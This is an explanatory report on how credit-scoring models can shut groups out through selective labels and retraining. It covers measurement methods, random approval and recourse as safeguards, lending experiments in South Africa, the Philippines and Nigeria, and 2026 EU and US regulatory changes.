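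The problem lies mostly in the credit reports themselves. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Short files, past defaults and little variety in types of loan together explain 46 percent of the gap for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants. Much of the rest occurs among people with no past defaults, perhaps because their incomes are less stable, which makes a first default harder to predict.

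#### How noise leads to rejections

A noisy score can hurt good applicants even if it is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender combines an applicant's score with the average for the applicant's group, and gives the score less weight when it is noisier. Suppose a group's average creditworthiness is 1 on some scale, the lender requires 3, and an applicant scores 4. If the score is precise and gets 90 percent of the weight, the lender's estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and it approves the loan. If the score is noisy and gets 60 percent, the estimate is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and the lender rejects the same applicant.

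To measure how much lenders know about applicants, Blattner and Nelson used the timing of federal examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks make more loans in those areas shortly before an examination, and the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If lenders knew nothing about risk, these borrowers would default as often as everyone else. A larger difference in default rates means lenders are better informed. Among non-minority borrowers, the default rate was 6.3 percent for the extra loans and 4.2 percent on average. Among minority borrowers, the rates were closer, at 6.9 and 5.5 percent.

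By the model's estimate, the typical error in minority applicants' scores is 2.2 times the error in other applicants' scores. If their scores were equally precise, minority applicants' approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the 17-point gap. Nearly half of this gain would come from fewer mistaken rejections.

For low-income applicants, equally precise scores would raise the approval rate by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with a gap of almost 18. The paper's abstract says equal precision would roughly halve the disparities for "disadvantaged groups", but for approval rates this matches only the minority result. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to those applicants. Both sets of estimates depend on a simplified model in which lenders compete until they make no profit and know how noisy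 each group's scores are.

Blattner and Nelson suggest that the pattern could perpetuate itself. People who get few loans have thin credit files, thin files make their scores noisy, and noisy scores lead to more rejections. Blattner and Nelson did not test whether this cycle occurs. It resembles persistent exclusion, but it involves the records that all lenders share.

#### People with no other credit

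If every lender rejects someone, there are no repayments to track. In Blattner and Nelson's data, 9 percent of rejected applicants, or about 2.5 million people, had no credit of any kind in the next two years. The share was 13 percent among rejected applicants for home-purchase mortgages.

A lender most needs to learn about the applicants this method can't follow. Anyone with a credit card has already satisfied another lender, so the applicants it can follow are probably better risks. If a group is shut out everywhere, a lender may learn little about most of its members from the few who have credit. Blattner told Stanford's business school that a bank could learn about the others by lending to some people with low scores and seeing who pays.

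### What approved loans can prove

Two papers from 2026 examine what a lender can establish from the outcomes it already has. Both look for conclusions that hold however the missing outcomes would have turned out, within stated limits.

Suppose a lender knows the outcomes of a quarter of its applicants, and half of those repaid. One model predicts that everyone repays and another that everyone defaults, so each is wrong about half of the known cases. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 12.5 percent of everyone and the second about 87.5 percent. If they would all have defaulted, the figures are reversed. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so it can't tell from them which model is better. *Hidden Tails* uses a similar example to explain why a lender must assume something about the people it rejected.

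Its assumption concerns odds. If approved applicants with certain features repay with probability *p*, then rejected applicants with the same features repay with a probability between

*p* / (*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) and Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*),

where Γ is the most that the odds can differ between the two. If *p* is 85 percent and Γ is 2, the range is 74 to 92 percent. A lender with a cutoff of 80 percent couldn't tell whether it should have approved them. If Γ is 1.3, the bottom of the range is 81 percent and they all qualify. The lender has to choose Γ from outside knowledge, because its own records don't contain it.

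More loans of the same kind won't remove all the uncertainty. In one simulation, *Hidden Tails* bounded a model's average error among its worst cases. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the width of the guaranteed range fell from 0.61 to 0.15. But 0.09 of that width came from the missing outcomes and would remain however large the sample.

The method also requires some approved loans for every kind of applicant. Almost half of the LendingClub applications from 2012 came from people with credit scores below 660, the company's minimum, and none of those applications led to a loan. Any estimate for these people has to extrapolate from borrowers with higher scores.

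Revealing a few hidden outcomes can remove much of the uncertainty if the lender picks the right ones. *Hidden Tails* took loans with known outcomes, concealed more than half, and then revealed about 16 percent of the concealed ones. Choosing the cases that most affected the calculation removed 61 percent of the uncertainty, while choosing at random removed 16 percent. A lender would have to make new loans to learn the hidden outcomes.

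#### Giving the current rule the benefit of the doubt

A lender may be able to prove that its approval rule is wrong without knowing the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) assume that the current rule is right about everyone whose outcome is missing. If another rule still makes fewer mistakes in each of two groups and doesn't widen the gap between their approval rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

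Suppose loan officers received 100 applications from people of a certain type and approved 60, of whom 54 repaid. The lender now uses a model that rejects everyone of this type. Even if the other 40 would all have defaulted, which is the assumption most favourable to the model, rejecting everyone would be wrong 54 times and approving everyone would be wrong 46 times, so the model is making a mistake. If the officers had approved only 40 people, of whom 36 repaid, the lender couldn't show that the model was making a mistake, because rejecting everyone might be wrong only 36 times and approving everyone 64 times.

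The test treats a wrongful denial and a default as equally bad. A lender that loses more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan would need stronger evidence.

This could help a lender that has replaced loan officers with a model, but not one whose only records come from the model it is testing. In that case, the model rejected everyone whose outcome is missing. The test assumes they would all have defaulted, so no rule could gain by approving them. Liu, Molinari and Velez exclude this situation by assuming that there are both repaid and defaulted loans among every kind of applicant.

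### The tests compared

The tests that need the least data can find an excluded group but can't show whether its members would have repaid.

| Test | Data it needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates by subgroup, before and after | Applications and decisions | That a known group has lost access | Whether the denials are deserved; small or unexpected combinations of features |
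| Old and new models on the same applications | A stored copy of the old model | Whom retraining has excluded | Which model is right; groups that both models reject |
| Noise added to scores | Repeated scores for many people | That a score affects the same person's later scores | People far below the cutoff; most feedback through retraining |
| Checkerboard predictions | Many decisions made by a pattern instead of the model | That predictions change who applies | Whether rejected people would repay |
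| Randomly assigned risk grades | Outcomes for everyone in the test | That a worse grade causes defaults | People who get no loan; effects that cancel out |
| Repayment of other debts | Credit bureau records after the denial | Whether a rejected group pays its other lenders | People with no other credit |
| Limits on hidden outcomes | Approved loans of every kind, and an outside estimate of Γ | The range in which the truth must lie | Groups with no approved loans |
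| Benefit of the doubt | Outcomes from a more lenient or less predictable rule | That another rule is better whatever the missing outcomes are | Groups with no approved loans; mistakes too small to prove |

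## Approving some rejected applicants, or telling them what to change

A lender that has stopped lending to a group can get new repayment records for that group only by lending to some of its members again. It can approve a few applicants who fall below the cutoff, usually at random, or tell rejected applicants what they could change to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse. The lender doesn't need to know which group is missing to use either method. Random approval costs the lender money when the extra borrowers default, and recourse leaves most of the work to the applicants.

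### How the safeguards work

Under uniform random approval, everyone the model denies has the same small chance of getting a loan. If the chance is 1 percent, a lender that denies 5,000 people makes about 50 extra loans. Weighted approval gives people with lower ratings a higher chance, in proportion to 1 divided by the rating, so someone rated at 0.10 is four times as likely to get a loan as someone rated at 0.40. The reasoning is that people near the cutoff may qualify anyway after a small change in the model, while people far below it probably won't.

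Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things within their control. For an applicant with features *x*, their software looks for the changes *a* that

minimise cost(*a*), such that the model approves *x* + *a* and *a* is feasible.

An applicant can pay off debts but can't change their age. In one example, an applicant the model denied could qualify by going from five credit cards to three, or by cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000.

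The advice applies to the current model, but the lender may have retrained it by the time the applicant returns. Under guaranteed recourse, the lender promises to approve anyone who made the changes, whatever the new model predicts.

### The trial

Chien and colleagues tested these safeguards on the eight simulated populations described earlier, with 100 new applicants in each of the 12 rounds. They report randomly approving 1 percent of denied applicants. Under recourse, everyone the lender denied followed its advice before applying again. Missing records of repaid loans, not a higher cutoff, had shut the group out in these simulations.

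The table gives the results for the main population.

| Safeguard | Group's approval rate | Overall approval rate | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 24.2% | 0.671 |
| Random approval | 14.6% | 18.6% | 0.738 |
| Weighted approval | 21.3% | 17.1% | 0.744 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 49.5% | 0.727 |
| Guaranteed recourse | 38.2% | 40.2% | 0.733 |
| Recourse and random approval | 53.0% | 54.0% | 0.738 |
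| Recourse and weighted approval | 48.7% | 49.5% | 0.738 |
| Guaranteed recourse and weighted approval | 38.0% | 40.0% | 0.736 |
| Exclusion never began | 58.6% | 33.8% | 0.777 |

Recourse combined with random approval seems to almost undo the exclusion, but approval rates are a poor measure of how well each method repaired the model. With random approval, the overall approval rate fell from 24.2 to 18.6 percent, even though the lender approved about 20 percent more people who would repay. The rate probably fell because it counts everyone who applies in a round, including people who reapply after a denial. The group's 14.6 percent rate is probably too low for the same reason.

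Recourse has the opposite effect on the figures, because people who follow the advice become stronger applicants. A lender with an undamaged model approves the group far more often than average because its members are better risks. With recourse and random approval, the group's approval rate was slightly below average, so the model still underrated its members.

True AUC measures the repair more directly. Random approval alone recovered about 63 percent of the lost AUC, and recourse alone recovered about 53 percent. Adding recourse to random approval got many more people approved but did not change the AUC.

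### Where the safeguards fell short

Chien and colleagues conclude that every method recovers from the exclusion, but they count any approval rate above zero for the group as recovery. That standard is easy to meet, since in one population the lender approved 2.7 percent of the group with no safeguard. Weighted approval reached only 1.2 percent in two populations where a lender unaffected by the exclusion would have approved about a third of the group. True AUC rose only from 0.729 to 0.733 in one of these populations and from 0.707 to 0.712 in the other.

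Weighted approval may have failed there because it picks the people with the lowest ratings. In these two populations, fewer members of the group are good risks, so many of the extra loans could have defaulted, which would have seemed to confirm the model's low ratings of the group.

The trial may also have included too few loans. In the main population, an undamaged lender would turn away about 790 of the 1,200 new applicants. If it then approved 1 percent of the people still waiting in each round, about 745 would still have no loan at the end. The published number for random approval is 447, which fits a rate nearer 10 percent. In the two populations where weighted approval failed, 825 and 839 people still had no loan, which fits a rate of 1 percent or less. The trial is therefore weak evidence that approving 1 percent of denied applicants is enough, at least for a lender this small.

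Recourse did worst in the population named after German credit data. Applicants who followed the advice became 32 percentage points less likely to repay on average, or 45 points less likely with guaranteed recourse. The model had evidently learned to give higher scores for changes that made people less likely to repay. But other results for this population look wrong. Random approval produced a true AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.678 for the lender that never excluded the group, and a few random loans could hardly explain such a large advantage.

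The results from the artificial populations are easier to interpret. In the main one, following the advice raised the chance of repayment by 21.7 percentage points, because the features the model used affected repayment. In a population where those features were only correlated with repayment, the gain was only 3.2 points. A real applicant might similarly meet a model's criteria by opening a savings account and putting ten dollars in it, without becoming much more likely to repay.

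### People whom no advice can help

A model that underrates a group asks more of its members than of anyone else. For example, imagine that the lender scores applicants by

*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*Z* − 0.5

and approves scores above 0, while the true log-odds of repayment are *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *Z* − 0.5. An outsider with *x*₁ and *x*₂ both at 0.5 scores 0.5 and gets a loan. A group member with the same features scores −1.5, despite an 82 percent chance of repaying. To qualify, that person would have to raise *x*₁ from 0.5 to more than 2.

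Sometimes applicants cannot change enough to be approved. In one version of their simulation, Chien and colleagues let applicants raise *x*₁ to at most 1.5, and enough of the group qualified for the lender to correct its model. When the limit was 1, the advice could not get the group approved, and the exclusion continued. A lender in this position might wrongly think the advice was a safeguard.

Raising a cutoff can leave some applicants with no way to qualify. Ustun and colleagues show this for a model that adds up yes-or-no features. If an applicant needs four of five features, someone who lacks one they cannot change, such as being over a certain age, can still qualify by meeting the other four. If the lender raises the requirement to five, that person cannot qualify whatever they do. Their software can prove that an applicant has no feasible route to approval, and it took less than a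 tenth of a second per case in their experiments. A lender could therefore count these people before raising its cutoff.

Advice can also get a person approved without giving the lender any data on the excluded group. If the model rejects applicants under 35 who have no credit card, the easiest advice is to get a card. Anyone who gets one leaves the group, and the lender still has no records of young borrowers without cards. Chien and colleagues warn that recourse may fail this way when people change the feature that defines the group. Random approval avoids this problem because it doesn't require applicants to change anything.

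### How long random approval takes

Chien and colleagues warn that random approval can be extremely slow. In their example, the excluded group makes up 1 percent of the people a lender denies, and the lender approves 1 percent of denied applicants at random. They calculate that the lender would take 100 rounds on average to make a single loan to the group.

That is right only if the lender denies about 100 people per round. The expected number of loans to the group in each round is

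number of denials × 0.01 × 0.01,

so the answer depends on the lender's size.

| Denials per round | Random approvals | Loans to the group | Rounds needed for 25 loans to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 |

A large lender could collect useful evidence fairly quickly, though in the earlier example even evidence from 25 loans led to a wrongful denial about 16 percent of the time.

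### What the extra defaults cost

The cost of approving rejected applicants depends mostly on how far below the cutoff the lender goes. Blattner and Nelson estimate that mortgage borrowers whom lenders barely approved had default rates 1 to 6 percentage points above average. At the online lender Monedo, which approved some applicants at random, those borrowers' default rate was 27 points higher than that of its ordinary borrowers.

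The next table applies gaps of 6 and 27 points to an invented lender whose ordinary borrowers default 8 percent of the time. On each $5,000 loan, the lender earns $500 if the borrower repays and loses $3,000 if the borrower defaults.

| 100 loans to | Defaults | Income from repaid loans | Losses from defaults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary borrowers | 8 | $46,000 | $24,000 | $22,000 profit |
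| People near the cutoff | 14 | $43,000 | $42,000 | $1,000 profit |
| Rejected applicants in general | 35 | $32,500 | $105,000 | $72,500 loss |

If this lender denies 10,000 people a year and approves 1 percent of them at random, it loses $72,500. That is less than 2 percent of the $4.4 million it would earn on 20,000 ordinary loans.

Approving rejected applicants at random may still be a poor way to find a small group. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 people belong to a group in which only 8 percent would default. Lending to all 400 would earn $88,000 a year. But only about four of the 100 random loans would go to the group each year, so the lender would need more than six years to make 25 loans to it, at a total cost of over $400,000.

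A lender that already suspects a particular group has been shut out can test this for much less money. It can run its old and new models on the same applications, as described earlier, list the people whom retraining has excluded, and approve 25 of them at random. The test costs about $18,000 if they default 35 percent of the time and makes a small profit if they default 8 percent of the time. Uniform random approval is more useful for finding groups that nobody suspects have been shut out.

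### Why a fixed cutoff can cost a lender money

Random approval can increase a lender's profit over time, even though the loans themselves may lose money. Kilbertus and colleagues measure profit as the average over all applicants of

(chance of approval) × (chance of repayment − *c*),

where *c* is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. If the lender knew everyone's chance of repayment, the most profitable rule would be a fixed cutoff at *c*, and approving anyone below it at random would be a waste. But the lender has only estimates. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if it starts by denying people who would repay often enough to be profitable, a rule that keeps denying them can look just as good as any other on the lender's own records.

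In one example, a group has 1,000 applicants per round, and the lender breaks even if 70 percent of borrowers repay. A repaid loan earns 0.3 units and a default loses 0.7. The lender thinks there is a 90 percent chance that half of the group would repay and a 10 percent chance that 85 percent would. Its best estimate of the repayment rate is therefore 53.5 percent, which is below the break-even rate, so a fixed cutoff keeps the whole group out.

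If it instead approves 2 percent of the group at random, it makes 20 loans and expects to lose 3.3. If the group turns out to be reliable, lending to everyone in it would earn 150 per round. Even at a 10 percent chance of this, the expected gain is about 15 per round. The sample could be misleading, because a group that repays half its loans would repay at least 14 out of 20 about 6 percent of the time. The lender would then lose about 200 in the next round before it had enough data to correct the mistake. Allowing for this, it can still expect to recover its costs in the first round after the test and gain about 15 in each later round.

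The calculation would look worse for a group of 50 applicants, or if repayment rates changed so fast that the evidence soon went out of date.

Reweighting fails when a fixed cutoff gives some applicants no chance of approval, but Kilbertus and colleagues show that it works when approval is partly random. A borrower who had a 2 percent chance of approval stands for 50 applicants, so 20 such borrowers stand for 1,000. If 17 of the 20 repay, the lender estimates that 850 of the 1,000 would have repaid. A lender can get as close as it likes to the highest possible profit by approving everyone who should qualify and shrinking the share of the rest that it approves. But very small chances of approval make the estimates erratic, because a single default by someone with a 0.1 percent chance counts as 1,000 defaults.

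The rule doesn't have to be random. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest that a lender could approve every *n*th applicant, which works as long as the order of applications is unrelated to repayment. But the rule must produce real loans. Ding and Sykes (2026), in *Exploration-Exploitation for Reject Inference*, use "exploration" to mean choosing which rejected applicants to label with estimates, so their method has the same weakness as other forms of reject inference.

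### Lenders that approved people at random

Several lenders outside the United States have approved marginal applicants at random, mostly to study how loans affect people's lives. Their experiments also show what random approval involves in practice.

| | South Africa | Philippines | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the experiment | 787 near misses | 1,601 with middling scores | 46,937 users of a loan app |
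| Whom it left out | 705 very weak applicants | Anyone with a score below 31 out of 100 | Applications flagged for fraud |
| Chance of random approval | 25 or 50% | 60 or 85% | 50% |
| Typical first loan | $127 for four months | $220 for 13 weeks | About $15 for 28 days |
| Repayment | 71.5% repaid in full | 7.4% written off | 7% of loans defaulted |

The South African experiment gives the clearest evidence on cost. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a lender whose managers thought branch staff were too strict. Loan officers at eight branches sorted the people they rejected into near misses and hopeless cases. A computer then randomly selected some of the near misses for approval. The officers' pay depended partly on repayment, and they approved only 53 percent of those selected.

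The experiment led to 172 loans. Borrowers repaid 71.5 percent of them in full, compared with 76.4 percent of ordinary first loans. The lender still made an estimated $32 on each, less than it made on ordinary loans. Because the officers chose which instructions to follow, these borrowers were probably the best of the applicants who had narrowly missed approval.

High interest also made the loans easier to justify. The lender charged 11.75 percent a month on the original amount, or 47 percent over four months. It would break even with about a third of borrowers defaulting, assuming it lost the entire loan on each default and had no other costs. The invented lender in the earlier example breaks even at a default rate of about 14 percent.

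The design in the Philippines was close to a partly random cutoff. For *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, Karlan and Zinman helped First Macro Bank build a scoring system for small businesses. The software rejected applicants who scored below 31 and approved those who scored above 59. Applicants in between had a 60 percent chance of approval if they scored 45 or less and an 85 percent chance if they scored more. The bank could use the results to revise its scoring model, which is also why a lender worried about lost evidence would approve some applicants at random. But it would learn nothing about applicants who scored below 31.

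*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Nigerian lender put 8 percent of new applicants into the experiment and approved half of those whatever their scores. Every new applicant who passed the fraud checks, even one with a low score, therefore had about a 4 percent chance of automatic approval. Only 7 percent of loans ended in default, but 23 percent of borrowers defaulted at least once. These figures cover everyone in the survey sample who borrowed, including people who would have qualified anyway, so they understate the likely cost of lending below the cutoff.

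Some experiments of this kind have also involved larger loans at lower interest rates. *Understanding the Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (2020) summarises one in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which a lender made loans averaging $1,848, at 22 percent a year, to applicants it would normally have considered too risky.

None of these experiments was designed to test whether a group that had lost access would regain it after retraining. They show that lenders can run such a policy, and in South Africa make money from it, but they don't show how quickly it would correct a model.

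### Is it fair to the borrowers?

The most serious objection to random approval is that it may harm the people it selects. Chien and colleagues point out that applicants may take a loan offer as a sign that the lender expects them to repay. If they default, their credit scores fall and they may find it harder to borrow later. Weighted approval makes this worse by choosing the people with the highest predicted risk of default.

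The experiments found mixed effects on borrowers, but no sign of severe harm on average. In South Africa, people whom the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job six to twelve months later, and fewer of their households had gone hungry, but they also appeared more stressed. The experiment had no detectable effect on credit scores up to 27 months later, and it made people more likely to have a score at all. In the Philippines, access to loans slightly reduced well-being, and borrowers' businesses employed fewer people, though borrowers were better able to cope with risk.

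In Nigeria, automatic approval clearly improved the well-being of people below the cutoff, mainly by reducing symptoms of depression. Björkegren and colleagues measured this after only about three months, when borrowers had not yet repaid 46 percent of the money. An average improvement can also hide serious harm to the minority who default.

Keeping loans small limits the damage when a borrower can't repay. The Nigerian lender offered first loans of roughly $3 to $35, charged no late fees and raised the limit for people who repaid. The size of the first offer made no significant difference to well-being, so a lender may be able to test rejected applicants with small loans. However, someone who can repay $15 may not be able to repay $5,000, and mortgage lenders can't make loans that small.

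Another objection is that random approval treats identical applicants differently. It also makes decisions harder to explain, which matters where the law requires lenders to give reasons for a denial. But a fixed cutoff always treats some nearly identical applicants differently, such as mortgage applicants with scores of 619 and 620. Under uniform random approval, everyone below the cutoff has the same chance of being approved.

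Turning away qualified applicants at random is harder to defend. The bank in the Philippines did this to some people with middling scores, without telling them that chance was involved. The South African applicants didn't know either, but the lender there denied nobody who would normally have got a loan. A lender that wants evidence about rejected applicants can likewise limit random decisions to people it would otherwise reject. Kilbertus and colleagues also suggest approving everyone who is predicted to repay and using chance only for the rest.

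Recourse avoids some of these problems, because applicants know what to do and can decide whether it is worth the effort. But it can be unfair to them when the lender retrains its model. In the main simulation, about 20 percent of people who followed the advice were still denied because the model had changed. The figure was 36 percent in a population where one of the model's two features was only a proxy for a real cause of repayment, and 49 percent where both were. A real applicant might spend two years paying down a debt and then learn that the new model gives more weight to something else.

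A guarantee protects the applicant and moves the risk to the lender. In the simulation where both features were stand-ins, the new model would have rejected 68.5 percent of the people the lender had promised to approve. Honouring the promise is fair to them, but it can require the lender to make loans it has good reason to expect will fail. The lender could reduce this risk by basing its advice only on things that clearly affect repayment, such as the size of the loan relative to income.

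Lenders can also limit random approval to people just below the cutoff. This keeps losses down and spares the weakest applicants from debts they probably can't repay. But, as with small amounts of noise, a group rated far below the cutoff would get no loans, even if the rating was wrong. Recourse is also most likely to require changes that people in this group can't make.

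## What the law and bank supervisors require

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a lender to approve some rejected applicants at random, or to check whether a group has disappeared from its new loans. The EU's AI Act comes closest with a provision on feedback loops, but that provision may not cover the way banks normally retrain their models, and it does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. US discrimination law protects only certain groups, and in 2026 federal agencies loosened both the rules under that law and their guidance to banks on managing models.

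### The EU provision on feedback loops

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are listed in Annex III. They include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except systems for detecting fraud. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they enter use must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

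This describes the lender's problem well, but the Act does not define "continue to learn". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That fits a model that updates itself whenever a loan is repaid, but US banks rarely use such models to approve loans. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), bank developers train an underwriting model on a whole data set at once, and the model stays the same until they launch a new version.

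On a narrow reading, Article 15(4) never applies to a periodically retrained model, because each version has stopped learning before anyone uses it. A broad reading treats scoring, lending and refitting as one system, which continues to learn whether it updates every second or every year. The recital supports the narrow reading, but annual retraining can shut a group out just as firmly as continuous learning, so the provision's purpose supports the broad one. A lender whose software refits the model every month without human approval is probably covered. It is much less clear whether a bank whose staff rebuild the model every two years is covered, and no court appears to have decided the question.

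Article 10 gives regulators a stronger legal basis, because it covers the training data of high-risk systems however they are updated. Developers must use data that is sufficiently representative of the people they intend to use the system on, and they must identify gaps in it. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a lender takes applications from renters who have just changed jobs but has no recent loans to any of them, its data has such a gap. No lender's data fully represents its applicants, though, so a regulator would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

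Most of these duties fall on the company that develops the system. If a bank buys scores from that company and sets its own cutoff, the developer may never learn that the bank raised the cutoff for a year.

The EU AI Act's duties for credit scoring were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and the National Law Review confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. The Act also exempts systems already in use on the starting date until their design changes significantly, and refitting an old model to new loans might not count as a significant change.

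### Discrimination law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others, unless the rule serves a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. A group that loses access to credit through retraining would normally have to rely on a disparate impact claim, since nobody intended the result.

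On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise it (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

The CFPB can change its regulation but not the statute. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts have consistently found that ECOA itself prohibits disparate impact. At least two lawsuits challenge the new rule. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* describes one in the District of Columbia. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports another, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed on 29 October.

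Disparate-impact liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep analyzing their lending for disparate impact. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed dropping its own disparate-impact regulations, which would leave the courts to apply the Act. For now, a mortgage lender that shuts out a mostly Black group through retraining faces a clearer legal risk than a credit card company that does the same.

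Even where disparate impact applies, the lender could use its own records to show that its model predicts repayment accurately, because they contain outcomes only for the people it approved. The applicants' best argument might be that a less harmful model exists. A second model could give the same ratings to everyone outside the excluded group and higher ratings to its members. If the lender has no recent loans to the group, the two models would do equally well on its recent records, but the second would approve more Black applicants. The lender could reply that nobody knows whether those applicants would repay, and on its records alone that would be true.

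The new rule also restricts one possible remedy, the special purpose credit programme, which lets a lender extend credit to a disadvantaged group whose members might not otherwise qualify. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define such a group, and for-profit lenders face further conditions. A lender that wanted to collect new repayment data from a racial group it had shut out would have to define the group some other way. A lender can make test loans to renters who have just changed jobs without such a programme, because the law does not protect people from being treated differently for renting or changing jobs.

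In a separate rule of 1 May 2026, the CFPB stopped requiring small-business lenders to report why they denied applications. Outsiders could have used that information to notice a sudden change in who was getting loans.

### What a denial letter reveals

ECOA requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The reasons must be specific and accurately describe what the lender considered. Under Regulation B, a lender can't simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

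Many lenders that use complex models calculate how much each feature lowered an applicant's score relative to a reference group, such as approved borrowers. FinRegLab gives an example in which four measures of late card payments contribute 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. The lender combines them into one reason, late card payments, with a total weight of 0.7, which leaves room in the letter for other reasons, such as high card balances.

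FinRegLab also describes a way to check these reasons. The lender takes a rejected applicant, replaces the values behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, and scores the applicant again. If the reason was accurate, the score should improve and the reason should move down the list.

Both steps test whether the letter matches the model, not whether the model is right. A renter in a new job might read that her time in the job was too short. That can be the true reason the model rejected her even if people like her nearly always repay and the lender hasn't lent to any of them in three years, but she wouldn't learn either fact from the letter.

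The letters could be more useful if the lender analyzed them in bulk. If "time in current job" became a far more common reason for denial after a retraining round, although applicants' job histories hadn't changed, the lender would know to check how the retrained model uses that factor.

### Guidance on model risk

US bank supervisors also publish guidance on managing models, and on 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 version. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and monitor whether it still works as clients, data or markets change. If its performance differs meaningfully from what they expected, they should consider adjusting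 or rebuilding it.

The guidance doesn't specifically address a change of cutoff. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a minimum score of 620 on its own may not count as a model. But the guidance covers how a bank uses a score, and recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. That advice would apply to a bank that restores its old cutoff after a strict year. If the bank has refitted its model only to borrowers rated above 0.90, it is now using the model to judge people near 0.80, where it has no recent loans.

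The amount of checking for a change to the model itself depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. A bank could reasonably scrutinize a routine refit with the same features less than a new design, even though a routine refit is enough to shut a group out.

Comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal the problem, because observed performance can hold steady or even improve while a group is shut out.

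The new guidance is also narrower and weaker than the old. The 2011 version defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", while the 2026 version refers to "adverse financial consequences". Wrongful denials mainly harm applicants, so banks have less reason to look for them under the new wording. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

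At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, so the guidance may change again.

### What large banks say they check

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, wrote its framework with a group of banks that an OCC programme had brought together. It describes voluntary good practice, and the banks do not necessarily endorse every technique in it. The framework appeared in the same month as the new guidance but refers to the old version.

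FinRegLab warns that a lender's records of its own loans are limited because the lender has already screened applicants for risk, a problem known as selective labels. It recommends that developers track the ratio of defaulters to repayers in each segment of applicants, to make sure the model has enough data on everyone it will score.

This check could reveal that a group is about to disappear from the lender's data. Suppose a lender made 900 loans to renters in new jobs in 2024, 40 in 2025, when its cutoff was stricter, and none in 2026. A table of loans by segment and year would show the gap before the lender launched its next model, but only if someone had thought to include these renters as a segment.

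FinRegLab prefers more representative data as a remedy. Developers can also give small segments more weight, but FinRegLab considers this less reliable, and it doesn't help a segment with no loans. For people below the current cutoff, the framework suggests reject inference, which can repeat the model's mistakes.

In a later check, developers test the finished model on loans from a more recent period that they held back from training. FinRegLab calls this the "gold standard" for finding out whether a model has fitted its training data too closely. But those loans also went only to approved applicants, so a group that is missing from the training data because of the lender's decisions will usually be missing from the test data too.

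Before launch, banks also write a monitoring plan that lists the measures they will track and what they will do if performance, incoming data or scores shift substantially. A small group can lose access to credit without triggering a response under the plan. If the predicted repayment probability falls by 0.10 for 2 percent of applicants, the average for all applicants falls by only 0.002.

FinRegLab's framework advises banks to consider a model together with the other rules that affect a decision, because testing the model alone can miss their effects. This is good advice for a lender changing its cutoff. The framework does not cover fair-lending tests in depth, because regulators were rewriting the fair-lending rules when FinRegLab published it.

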